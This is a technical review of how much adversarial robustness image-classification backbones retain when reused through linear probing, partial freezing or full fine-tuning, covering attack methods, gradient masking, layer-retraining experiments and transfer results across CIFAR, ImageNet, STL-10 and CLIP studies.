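# How much adversarial robustness survives when a robust backbone is reused: linear probing, partial freezing and full fine-tuning

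## Robust backbones, ways of reusing them, and how surviving robustness is measured

Transfer learning means taking a neural network trained on one task and adapting it to another. People use it when they have too few labelled images for the new task, or too little computing power, to train a network from scratch. In computer vision, the original network is most often trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The part that can be reused is the backbone, which consists of all the layers below the final classifier and turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A new classifier, called the head, is added on top and trained to predict the new classes from these features.

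Robust backbones are trained to keep giving the right answer when someone alters an image slightly to cause a mistake. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) reports that this often increases training time by an order of magnitude or more, and that robustness suffers on small datasets. One way to avoid repeating this training is to do it once, on a large dataset, and use only ordinary images in later training. How much robustness survives depends on how the backbone is reused and how robustness is measured.

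### Adversarial examples and budgets

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. Suppose the network correctly assigns an image $x$ to class $c$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if the network scores some other class highest for $x'$ and the distance between $x$ and $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The changes can be very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

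A budget $\varepsilon$ is meaningful only for a specified distance. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, the attacker may change every pixel, but no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so these budgets appear as fractions such as 8/255, and some papers drop the denominator and write $\varepsilon = 8$. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. An $\varepsilon$ of 3 under $L_2$ is therefore a different limit from an $\varepsilon$ of 3/255 under $L_\infty$.

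Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that this one missed. This follows from Carlini and Wagner's distinction between attacking a network and proving it safe.

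### PGD, CW and AutoAttack

Most attacks in this literature are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients from them. The workhorse is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use this update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

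Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the correct label, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps, usually from a random starting point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times on a handful of images, found that the final losses were tightly clustered, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

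Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW) turns the problem around and looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation $\delta$. The function $f$ is a margin, calculated as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the class the attacker wants, with negative values set to zero. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. Once the attack succeeds, the margin is zero and the search only shrinks the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that this is an advantage over cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Transfer papers often report a "CW-20" column. Since the original attack has no fixed budget, that label most naturally means 20 steps of the PGD search run on the margin loss.

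*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks: two PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and one using a rescaled margin; an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation; and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein re-evaluated 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 of them. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

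### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and the inner maximum is the highest loss that any $\delta$ in $S$ can cause on image $x$ with label $y$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst-case loss over image-label pairs drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimization finds the weights $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only the zero perturbation.

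Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so each training step runs a few PGD steps on the current batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. The justification is Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point, though neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions.

Adversarial training increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In Shafahi and colleagues' baseline table, a standard CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 95.01% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD-20 at 8/255. The adversarially trained network has 87.25% and 45.84%.

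### Three ways of reusing a backbone

Linear probing trains a new linear head and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. Training solves $\min_w \ell(z(x,\theta^*), y, w)$, where $z(x,\theta^*)$ denotes the backbone's features, $w$ the head's weights and $\ell$ the loss on the new task. With 2,048 features and 100 classes, the head has about 205,000 trainable parameters. Some papers call this method "fixed-feature transfer".

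Partial fine-tuning trains the head and some of the backbone's layers, typically those nearest the output, and freezes the rest. Full fine-tuning, or "full-network transfer", starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them. Any of these procedures counts as clean fine-tuning if the training images are unperturbed.

A backbone with frozen weights can still change during linear probing if it contains batch-normalisation layers, as many image networks do. These layers rescale features using running averages of their mean and variance, which can keep changing while every weight stays fixed. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) mention in a footnote to *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that they froze the weights but not the batch statistics. A backbone treated this way computes somewhat different features at the end of linear probing than at the start, so two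 studies that both describe "training only the head" may not have run the same experiment.

### Inherited robustness and two ratios

Inherited robustness is robust accuracy on the new task after training there on clean images only. Two ratios are natural measures of how much robustness survived. The *robust-to-clean ratio* divides inherited robustness by clean accuracy on the new task. The *new-to-source ratio* divides inherited robustness by the original network's robust accuracy on its original task.

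The two can disagree about which model did better. Here are two invented models:

| | Robust accuracy, source task | Clean accuracy, new task | Robust accuracy, new task | Robust-to-clean ratio | New-to-source ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Model B has the higher robust-to-clean ratio because an attacker overturns a smaller fraction of its correct answers, but it has few correct answers to begin with. Model A has the higher new-to-source ratio and classifies more images correctly under attack, which is probably what a user cares about.

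Both ratios can be misleading. A head that always outputs the same class scores 10% on a balanced ten-class task, with or without an attacker, so its robust-to-clean ratio is a perfect 1. The new-to-source ratio compares tasks of unequal difficulty. Shafahi and colleagues' robust ImageNet network reaches 59.05% clean accuracy and roughly 27% under PGD-20 at $\varepsilon = 5$, on a task with 999 wrong classes, whereas CIFAR-10 has nine. A ratio between those two tasks mixes retention with the change in difficulty, and it can exceed 1. Both ratios need to be reported with the raw accuracies.

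### The control, and what has to match

If a head on a robust backbone scores 20% under attack, it may have inherited the backbone's robustness, but the score could also come from a weak attack or from some quirk of the new dataset or the head's training. Putting a standard backbone of the same architecture through the same training and attack shows how much of the score depends on adversarial training. If the standard backbone scores 15%, most of the 20% has nothing to do with adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues ran this control, and their standard backbones scored between 0.00% and 0.05% under PGD-20 after head-only training, so the robust accuracy they report for robust backbones does depend on those backbones being robust.

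Comparing numbers across studies, or even across tables in one paper, requires three more things to match.

- **Budget.** Shafahi and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 8$ for networks first trained on CIFAR images and $\varepsilon = 5$ for those first trained on ImageNet, because their robust ImageNet network does not withstand the larger budget. A higher score at 5 than at 8 is no evidence of a better backbone. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) goes further, arguing that comparison at any single budget cannot fully show how models perform, and plots accuracy against a range of budgets.
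- **Image size.** CIFAR images are 32 pixels on a side and ImageNet networks usually take 224, so researchers enlarge them sevenfold in each direction. An attacker who acts after the enlargement controls 49 times as many pixel values. Under $L_2$ the meaning of the budget shifts too: copy each pixel of a perturbation into a 7×7 block and its length grows by a factor of 7, so $\varepsilon = 3$ on the enlarged image corresponds to about 0.43 on the original. Shafahi and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by adversarially training comparison networks on enlarged CIFAR images as well.
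- **Attack.** For an ordinary adversarially trained network, switching from PGD to AutoAttack tends to cost a few points. For some other networks it costs everything.

### Gradient masking

That last case has a name. Gradient masking occurs when an attack fails because the network's gradients are useless to it (in the simplest case because they vanish), although adversarial examples exist well within the budget. Croce and Hein show how this happens with cross-entropy. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ for the probability computed from those scores. The gradient that PGD follows is

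$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is nearly 1 and every other $p_i$ is nearly 0, so all the coefficients are close to zero. The computer then rounds the result to exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. One published CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of Croce and Hein's attack but 40.22% under the full ensemble, and another fell from 89.48% to 0.00%. Dividing the first defence's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

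The problem is common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found seven defences relying on it at a single conference. Besides overconfidence, its causes include non-differentiable operations and randomness at test time. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a more recent defence whose loss surface is so spiky that gradient steps get stuck.

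Simple checks can help show whether an evaluation overstates robustness. Attack success should rise with the perturbation budget, and accuracy should fall to random guessing at large distortions, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that do not, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes. Another check is to build adversarial examples on a substitute network and try them on the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used this method to get around gradient masking.

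Clean fine-tuning could plausibly cause this problem. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the class scores grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly, so a head trained for long enough on clean images may become very confident. A control with a standard backbone may not reveal the problem, because masking can affect the robust model alone. A PGD score is stronger evidence of robustness when an attack on the margin loss gives a similar score, and an AutoAttack score is stronger evidence still.

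### Better clean accuracy is a separate question

Salman and colleagues' paper is easy to mistake for evidence that robustness transfers. Its subject is whether robust ImageNet backbones give better *clean* accuracy on new tasks, and its transfer results involve no attack on the new task. The comparison covers 12 image classification datasets, with results averaged over ten runs. Two of the datasets show the range, CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car:

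| Clean accuracy | Robust backbone | Standard backbone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed-feature | 95.50% | 81.29% |
| CIFAR-10, full-network | 98.70% | 97.72% |
| Cars, fixed-feature | 51.35% | 44.54% |
| Cars, full-network | 91.37% | 91.37% |

When the backbones are frozen, the robust one is well ahead on both datasets. Full fine-tuning shrinks its lead to one point on CIFAR-10 and eliminates it on Cars.

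The table's columns show that freezing the robust backbone lowers accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Cars, where ImageNet features evidently do a poor job of telling one car model from another. A task like Cars therefore calls for full fine-tuning, but doing that on clean images removes most or all of the robustness.

Each "robust" entry in the table is the best result over several architectures and several $L_2$ training budgets. On CIFAR-10, the best fixed-feature backbone was trained against $\varepsilon = 3$. On Cars, it was trained against only $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and the same architecture trained at $\varepsilon = 3$ got 43.26%, slightly below the best standard backbone. What helps on Cars is therefore hardly resistance to attack in the usual sense. Salman and colleagues suspect that fine-grained tasks depend on small details that a large training budget teaches the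 network to ignore. When they shrank the Cars images to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, destroying the detail, the best budget for a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image network) under fixed-feature transfer rose from 0.5 to 3. They say this supports the hypothesis but do not call it proof.

Studies disagree even on whether a robust backbone gives higher clean accuracy after transfer. Shafahi and colleagues moved a ResNet-50 from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 by training only the head, and got 90.49% with the standard backbone and 88.33% with the robust one. In the closest comparison from Salman and colleagues, whose robust ResNet-50 was trained against $L_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, the standard backbone reached 78.16% and the robust one 93.35%. The robust figures differ by 5 points and the standard figures by 12, so most of the disagreement is in the standard baseline, and perhaps in how each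 group trained its heads.

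## Retraining the last layers on the original task

Moving a robust backbone to a new task gives some layers new weights and requires the network to distinguish different classes. Either change could lower robust accuracy. Several groups have isolated the effect of the new weights by keeping the task fixed. They take a network adversarially trained on a dataset such as CIFAR-10, retrain part of it on clean images from the same dataset, and attack the result.

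### Resetting blocks from the output end

Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment on two robust Wide-ResNet 32-10 networks, which are 32-layer image networks with extra-wide layers. Mądry and colleagues had trained one on CIFAR-10, and Shafahi's group trained the other on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs in 100 classes. Before retraining, robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 was 45.84% for the CIFAR-10 network and 22.76% for the CIFAR-100 network.

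They split the network into 17 blocks and numbered them from the output, so block 1 is the classifier. They call the blocks with the lowest numbers the "deepest", meaning nearest the output and furthest from the image. For a given $k$, the experiment goes as follows:

1. Replace the weights of blocks 1 to $k$ with random ones.
2. Freeze all the other blocks at their robust values.
3. Train the new blocks on clean images for 20,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.001.
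4. Attack the whole network with PGD-20 at 8/255.

They started with $k=1$ and released one more block each time until nothing was frozen.

Robust accuracy did not fall when Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last few blocks. It rose slightly above the baseline when they retrained just the classifier and the batch-normalisation block before it. As they retrained more blocks, it dropped suddenly. They plot where the drop occurs but do not give the block number in the text. The slight rise deserves little weight because they attacked these networks only with PGD and did not rule out gradient masking.

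Resetting all 17 blocks is the same as ordinary training from scratch, and the paper's ordinarily trained networks score 0.00% robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack therefore had to collapse somewhere between $k=0$ and $k=17$. The experiment shows that it stays level at first, so several layers near the output can learn from clean images alone without making the network easier to attack.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from robust deep features and survives retraining on top of them. The first claim goes slightly further than the experiment supports. Because the released blocks start from random weights, the experiment shows which frozen layers are *sufficient* for robustness when all the layers above them are trained only on clean images. If robust accuracy collapses when block 8 is released, the robustness was not necessarily in block 8. The blocks still frozen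 may have left too much for clean training to relearn, and what it relearned may not be robust. The experiment also doesn't cover the usual practice in fine-tuning, which starts from the robust weights and changes them a little.

### Making the cut from the other side

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) extended the design. They divided each network into six modules, chose a cut-off point, and reset and retrained every module on one side of it, using clean images for robust networks and adversarial images for standard ones. On CIFAR-10, they tested two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older architecture without shortcut connections) against 200-step PGD attacks.

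Shafahi's design does not test what happens when the *early* modules of a robust network are retrained. On CIFAR-10, resetting the first two modules and training them on clean images removed the robustness and barely changed clean accuracy, even though every later module kept its robust weights. So robust late layers cannot make up for fragile early ones. Consistent with this, adversarially retraining only the late layers of a standard network failed to make it robust. When Siddiqui and Breuel instead adversarially retrained a standard ResNet-18 layer by layer from the input, the gain in robust accuracy levelled off after the first seven layers, with the first layer contributing the most.

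They also compared the features that clean and attacked images produce inside a ResNet-50 by projecting them into two dimensions. In a standard network, the two sets of features already differ after the first block and hardly overlap by the fourth, whereas in an adversarially trained network they largely coincide. This may explain why clean training is enough for the late layers, since the features they receive from an attacked image resemble those they were trained on. But the projection can distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

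On ImageNet, the first two modules of a ResNet-50 were no longer enough, and the middle modules mattered as well. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because most of the parameters lie in the later modules. They had also switched to single-step adversarial training, which takes less compute, and to a perturbation budget of 4/255, so the dataset is not the only difference. Still, most of the robust backbones people reuse come from ImageNet, and a rule taken from CIFAR-10, such as "freeze the first few layers", may freeze too little of them.

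### When retraining the classifier alone costs robustness

In every version of this account, the last linear layer is the safest part to retrain. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) noted in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* that Shafahi's group had tested this claim on very few models, and they tested whether it generalises. They froze the backbone, reset the linear classifier and trained it for 15 epochs (passes through the training set) on clean images from the original task. Their CIFAR networks were ResNet-18s, adversarially trained with $L_2$ budgets from 0.5 to 4. For ImageNet they used robust networks released by Salman and colleagues. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at the budget used in its training.

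| Network | $L_2$ budget | Clean accuracy, original → retrained | Robust accuracy, original → retrained | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 88.34% → 88.78% | 68.30% → 67.16% | 98% |
| | 1 | 80.14% → 82.53% | 51.44% → 46.77% | 91% |
| | 2 | 64.43% → 72.23% | 33.38% → 20.36% | 61% |
| | 3 | 59.25% → 67.69% | 22.85% → 8.71% | 38% |
| | 4 | 46.54% → 56.48% | 16.26% → 4.87% | 30% |
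| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 73.16% → 73.19% | 63.41% → 62.31% | 98% |
| | 3 | 62.83% → 64.06% | 38.94% → 34.53% | 89% |
| | 5 | 56.13% → 58.70% | 27.78% → 22.10% | 80% |

In every row, retraining lowered robust accuracy by more than it raised clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results are less consistent. At a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 36.07% to 36.67%, and at budgets of 3 and 4, clean accuracy gained more percentage points than robust accuracy lost. The relative loss in robust accuracy was just as severe, however, with a fall from 6.35% to 1.67% at a budget of 4.

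Carletti and colleagues attribute the result to the mix of features that adversarial training leaves in the frozen backbone. Some combinations of these features hold up under attack, while others predict the class well on clean images but fail under attack. Training on adversarial examples penalized the original classifier for relying on the second kind, but training a new classifier on clean images carries no such penalty. The new classifier may also have smaller margins between class scores, so any remaining movement of the features is more likely to change its prediction. This explanation fits the trend in the table. At a small budget, the original classifier is already nearly as accurate on clean images as a new one can be, so retraining can improve little. At a large budget, the original classifier has lost a lot of clean accuracy, and the new one recovers some of it by using fragile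 features.

The two papers look contradictory, but much of the conflict disappears once the networks are matched. Their budgets cannot be compared directly, because Shafahi's networks faced $L_\infty$ attacks. Clean accuracy is a rough substitute, since it tends to fall as adversarial training gets harsher:

- **CIFAR-10.** Shafahi's network has 87.25% clean accuracy, close to the 88.34% of Carletti's network at a budget of 0.5. That one lost only 1.14 points of robust accuracy.
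- **CIFAR-100.** Shafahi's network has 59.87%, which lies between Carletti's networks at budgets of 0.5 and 1. Those changed by +0.60 and −1.06 points.

The two studies report nearly the same results where they overlap, and the large losses come from networks trained much more harshly than any Shafahi's group tested. The remaining difference of a point or so could come from almost anything in the set-up. For example, Shafahi's networks are wider, and the slight gain came when the last batch-normalisation block was retrained too. Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

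Whether retraining only the head preserves robustness depends on the network. A large gain in clean accuracy is a warning sign, because on the original task that gain must come from features the robust classifier did not rely on.

### Updating robust weights instead of resetting them

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, kept the robust weights as a starting point. They wanted to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs without giving up robustness, and they looked for a layer that could change harmlessly. To find one, they defined a score called module robust criticality (MRC), where a "module" is a single layer:

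$$\mathrm{MRC}(i) = \max_{\|\Delta\theta^{(i)}\| \le \epsilon\|\theta^{(i)}\|} \mathcal{R}(\theta + \Delta\theta) - \mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the loss on adversarial examples, $\theta^{(i)}$ the weights of layer $i$, and $\Delta\theta$ a change to those weights only. The $\epsilon$ here limits the change to the weights and is unrelated to the attacker's budget. Zhu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so MRC is the largest increase in the network's robust loss that can result from changing one layer's weights by up to 10% of their size.

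Finding the worst weight change exactly would require a new attack for every candidate set of weights. The experiment instead used one set of adversarial examples, made with ten steps of PGD on the original network, and then searched for the worst change by gradient ascent.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the scores vary widely across layers. The lowest is for `layer2.1.conv2`, a convolution in the second of the network's four stages. The worst change to it raises the robust loss by 0.09 and lowers robust accuracy by 2.86 points. The worst change to `layer4.1.conv1`, in the last stage, raises the robust loss by 12.94 and lowers robust accuracy by about 53 points, nearly all the network has.

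The most critical layer is close to the output, but this does not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments. MRC measures how sensitive a layer is to the worst possible change, and a layer can be very sensitive to that change but barely affected by the changes that clean training makes. A malicious change to a late layer can also scramble the class scores directly, which would presumably ruin the network's answers on clean images too, so MRC does not distinguish a loss of robustness from a general loss of function.

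Fine-tuning bears this out. Zhu and colleagues trained different parts of the ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs and attacked the results with PGD-10 at 8/255:

| Part fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original robust network) | 81.46% | 53.63% |
| All layers | 83.56% | 52.66% |
| Last layer | 83.35% | 52.75% |
| Most critical layer | 83.36% | 52.48% |
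| Least critical layer | 83.44% | 53.65% |

Fine-tuning the most critical layer on clean images reduced robust accuracy by 1.15 points, whereas the worst change to that layer could reduce it by 53. Fine-tuning every layer reduced it by less than one point, but resetting every layer and training on clean images would leave no robustness. Starting from robust weights therefore preserves much more robustness on the same task, at least in a short run at a low learning rate. The fine-tuned network's clean accuracy was 83.56%, well below the roughly 95% that ordinary training gives a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, so the weights had probably not moved very far.

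The least critical layer's advantage in the table is less certain. The last step of Zhu and colleagues' full method blends the original and fine-tuned weights and keeps the blend with the best clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robustness. The bottom row matches the full method's result. The other rows each lose about a point of robustness, so they cannot have met the same condition. A plot of the intermediate blends gives a fairer comparison, and it does favour the least critical layer on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, however, fine-tuning the most critical layer could also improve both clean and robust accuracy.

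Using the scores to choose more than one layer did not help either. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together gave 52.47% robust accuracy, lower than fine-tuning all layers. Zhu and colleagues note that they compute each score with the other layers held constant, so the scores give little information about the effect of changing several layers at once.

They also prove that MRC is an upper bound on how much the robust loss can rise when a layer's weights stay within the limit, which follows directly from its definition as a maximum. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because gradient ascent may miss the worst weight change, adversarial examples regenerated for the new weights could do more damage than the stored ones, and fine-tuning does not enforce the limit. The empirical result is more useful. Across three architectures and three datasets, the full method raised clean accuracy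 by 0.48 to 2.53 points and kept PGD-10 accuracy within 0.1 points of its starting value.

In a second experiment, Shafahi and colleagues fine-tuned their robust networks on clean images from the original dataset, first the classifier alone and then all the layers, with a penalty on feature drift, meaning how far the backbone's features for an image move from their original values. With the weakest penalty, robust accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 45.84% to 45.31% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.76% to 21.83% on CIFAR-100. With a penalty ten times stronger, it rose slightly above the starting values, to 46.54% and 23.95%, and clean accuracy still improved. These changes are small, and the penalty was meant to prevent larger ones, but they agree with Zhu's result that robust weights can undergo some clean training on their original task without losing much robustness.

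Theory gives a reason to expect the damage to grow with further training. *Feature Purification* (2020) analyses a two-layer network whose inputs are sparse combinations of basic patterns. Clean training gives each neuron one main pattern plus a faint mixture of all the others. The mixture hardly responds to natural images, so it does not harm clean accuracy and nothing in clean training removes it. An attacker can exploit it by adding a little of every pattern at once. Even if each neuron starts with a perfectly pure pattern, continued clean training gradually adds the mixture. If deep networks behave similarly, the one-point loss after ten epochs would grow with more training, but Zhu's experiment is too short to test this.

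### Vision transformers

The networks so far are all convolutional. Vision transformers instead cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector in an embedding layer, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks that use attention to combine information across patches. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions, make it robust. They moved modules from an adversarially fine-tuned copy of CLIP into a standard one, starting at the input.

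On Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects, the standard model scored 0% under attack at 4/255. Replacing only its embedding layer with the robust copy's raised this to 55.0%, and also replacing the attention step of the first block raised it to 80.7%. Further replacements added little. The later blocks in these hybrids are ordinary CLIP weights, so the hybrids resemble Shafahi's arrangement of robust layers near the input and clean-trained layers above. On Flowers102, a dataset not used in the adversarial fine-tuning, replacing more of the later layers reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

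Nie and colleagues trace the effect to two changes. The robust embedding layer responds more to coarse shapes than to fine detail, which dampens the kind of noise that attacks add. The output of the first attention step also barely depends on the image. Its outputs for a random photograph and a blank white picture have an average cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP.

The reported percentages are hard to trust. One of the paper's adversarially fine-tuned baselines averages 49.6% accuracy on clean images over 16 datasets and 48.4% under PGD at 4/255, a suspiciously small loss. The paper labels its main results "AutoAttack", but the averages match, to the decimal, those it lists for only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. For some of the paper's own defended models, plain PGD found more adversarial examples than that attack did. A stronger evaluation would probably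 lower the figures of 55.0% and 80.7%. It might not change the order of importance, but nobody has shown that.

Other recent work on transformers points the same way, but the evidence is less direct. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) cancels an attack's effects in chosen layers and measures how much accuracy returns. Cancelling them in the first layer alone restores most of the accuracy, while cancelling them only in the last few layers leaves it near zero. This shows where an attack can be stopped, which is not quite the same as showing where adversarial training stores robustness. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that fine-tuning changed a transformer's attention but did not fundamentally change the sparse features it learned.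 However, they trained on corruptions such as blurring, and a network that copes with blur may still fail against an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation.

None of these transformer studies resets the late blocks of a robust model and retrains them on clean images. So far, the convolutional experiments are the only direct test of how much of a robust network can be retrained on clean data without losing robustness.

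## Training only a new head on a new task

Retraining the classifier on the original task has an advantage because adversarial training shaped the frozen features around the same classes. Linear probing on another dataset lacks this advantage. The new head must separate different classes using those features, and it is trained only on clean images.

### From one dataset to another

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues froze a backbone, trained a new last layer on clean images from another dataset, and attacked the resulting network with 20-step PGD and 20-step CW. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for backbones first trained on CIFAR images and 5/255 for the ResNet-50s first trained on ImageNet. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of a network adversarially trained on the new task itself, where the paper reports one.

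| Source → new task | Standard backbone: clean / PGD-20 | Robust backbone: clean | Robust backbone: PGD-20 | Robust backbone: CW-20 | Adversarially trained on new task: PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% | 17.70% | 17.43% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 49.66% / 0.00% | 41.59% | 11.63% | 9.68% | 22.76% |
| Half of CIFAR-100 → other half | 71.44% / 0.00% | 58.48% | 15.86% | 15.30% | – |
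| Half of CIFAR-100 → same half | 80.20% / 0.00% | 64.96% | 25.16% | 25.56% | – |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% | 22.66% | 26.01% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% | 15.21% | 18.34% | 29.54% |

The robust backbones pass on some robustness, since models built on the standard ones have practically none. Whether the amount is large depends on the comparison. Shafahi and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 model keeps most of the roughly 27% robust accuracy that their robust network has on ImageNet. The ratio is 0.84, but it overstates how much robustness transfers because CIFAR-10 is the easier task. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on enlarged CIFAR-10 images reaches 53.11%, so the transferred model has 43% of the robust accuracy that the same architecture can reach on this task. Across the four transfers that allow this comparison, the share ranges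 from 39% to 51%.

An advantage of training only a new head is that the user doesn't have to generate adversarial examples on the new task. Shafahi and colleagues also report that the models transferred from ImageNet are considerably more accurate on clean images than the ones adversarially trained on CIFAR.

### New classes and distant datasets

The two rows on halves of CIFAR-100 come closest to isolating the effect of new classes. Shafahi and colleagues split the 100 classes at random, trained a backbone on one half, and then trained heads on each half. Moving to the unfamiliar half lowers clean accuracy by a tenth in relative terms, about the same as for the standard backbone, but robust accuracy falls by more than a third. The features are still good enough to recognise the new classes, but the head evidently relies more on features that an attacker can change. Adversarial training did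 not reward making a feature stable if it wasn't needed to recognise the original classes.

One random half of the classes may be harder than the other, and the paper does not report the experiment with the halves swapped. Shafahi and colleagues also average the two rows, which gives 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy, and compare this with a network adversarially trained on all of CIFAR-100, which scores 59.87% and 22.76%. They conclude that the transferred classifier matches the adversarially trained one. But the transferred heads were less robust even though their task was easier, with 50 classes each instead of 100.

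They also conclude that robustness transfers better between similar datasets. The rest of their table isn't enough to establish this, because the new task changes from row to row. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provides a better test. It is mainly about pretraining without labels, but its baselines include ResNet-18s that were adversarially trained with labels on four datasets and then all transferred to STL-10. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, nine of which are also in CIFAR-10. In every case the head was trained on clean images, and the attack was PGD-20 at 8/255.

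| Source dataset | Robust accuracy on source | Clean accuracy on STL-10 | Robust accuracy on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.40% | 54.70% | 30.45% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes of photographs) | 16.03% | 60.93% | 24.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.41% | 51.11% | 23.63% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.03% | 38.97% | 13.81% |

The SVHN backbone is nearly as robust on its own task as the CIFAR-10 one, but it transfers less than half as much robustness. Its robust accuracy of 13.81% on the new task is close to the 10% that a constant answer would score. The tables include no standard backbone, so it is unclear how much of that 13.81% comes from adversarial training. The TinyImageNet backbone has higher robust accuracy on STL-10 than on its own dataset, a new-to-source ratio of 1.5, mostly because ten classes are easier than 200. It also gives the best clean accuracy on STL-10, but not the best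 robust accuracy. So neither a backbone's original robust accuracy nor its clean accuracy on the new task predicts how much robustness it will transfer. Similarity between the two tasks is a better predictor here, although four datasets that also differ in size and number of classes are thin evidence for a rule.

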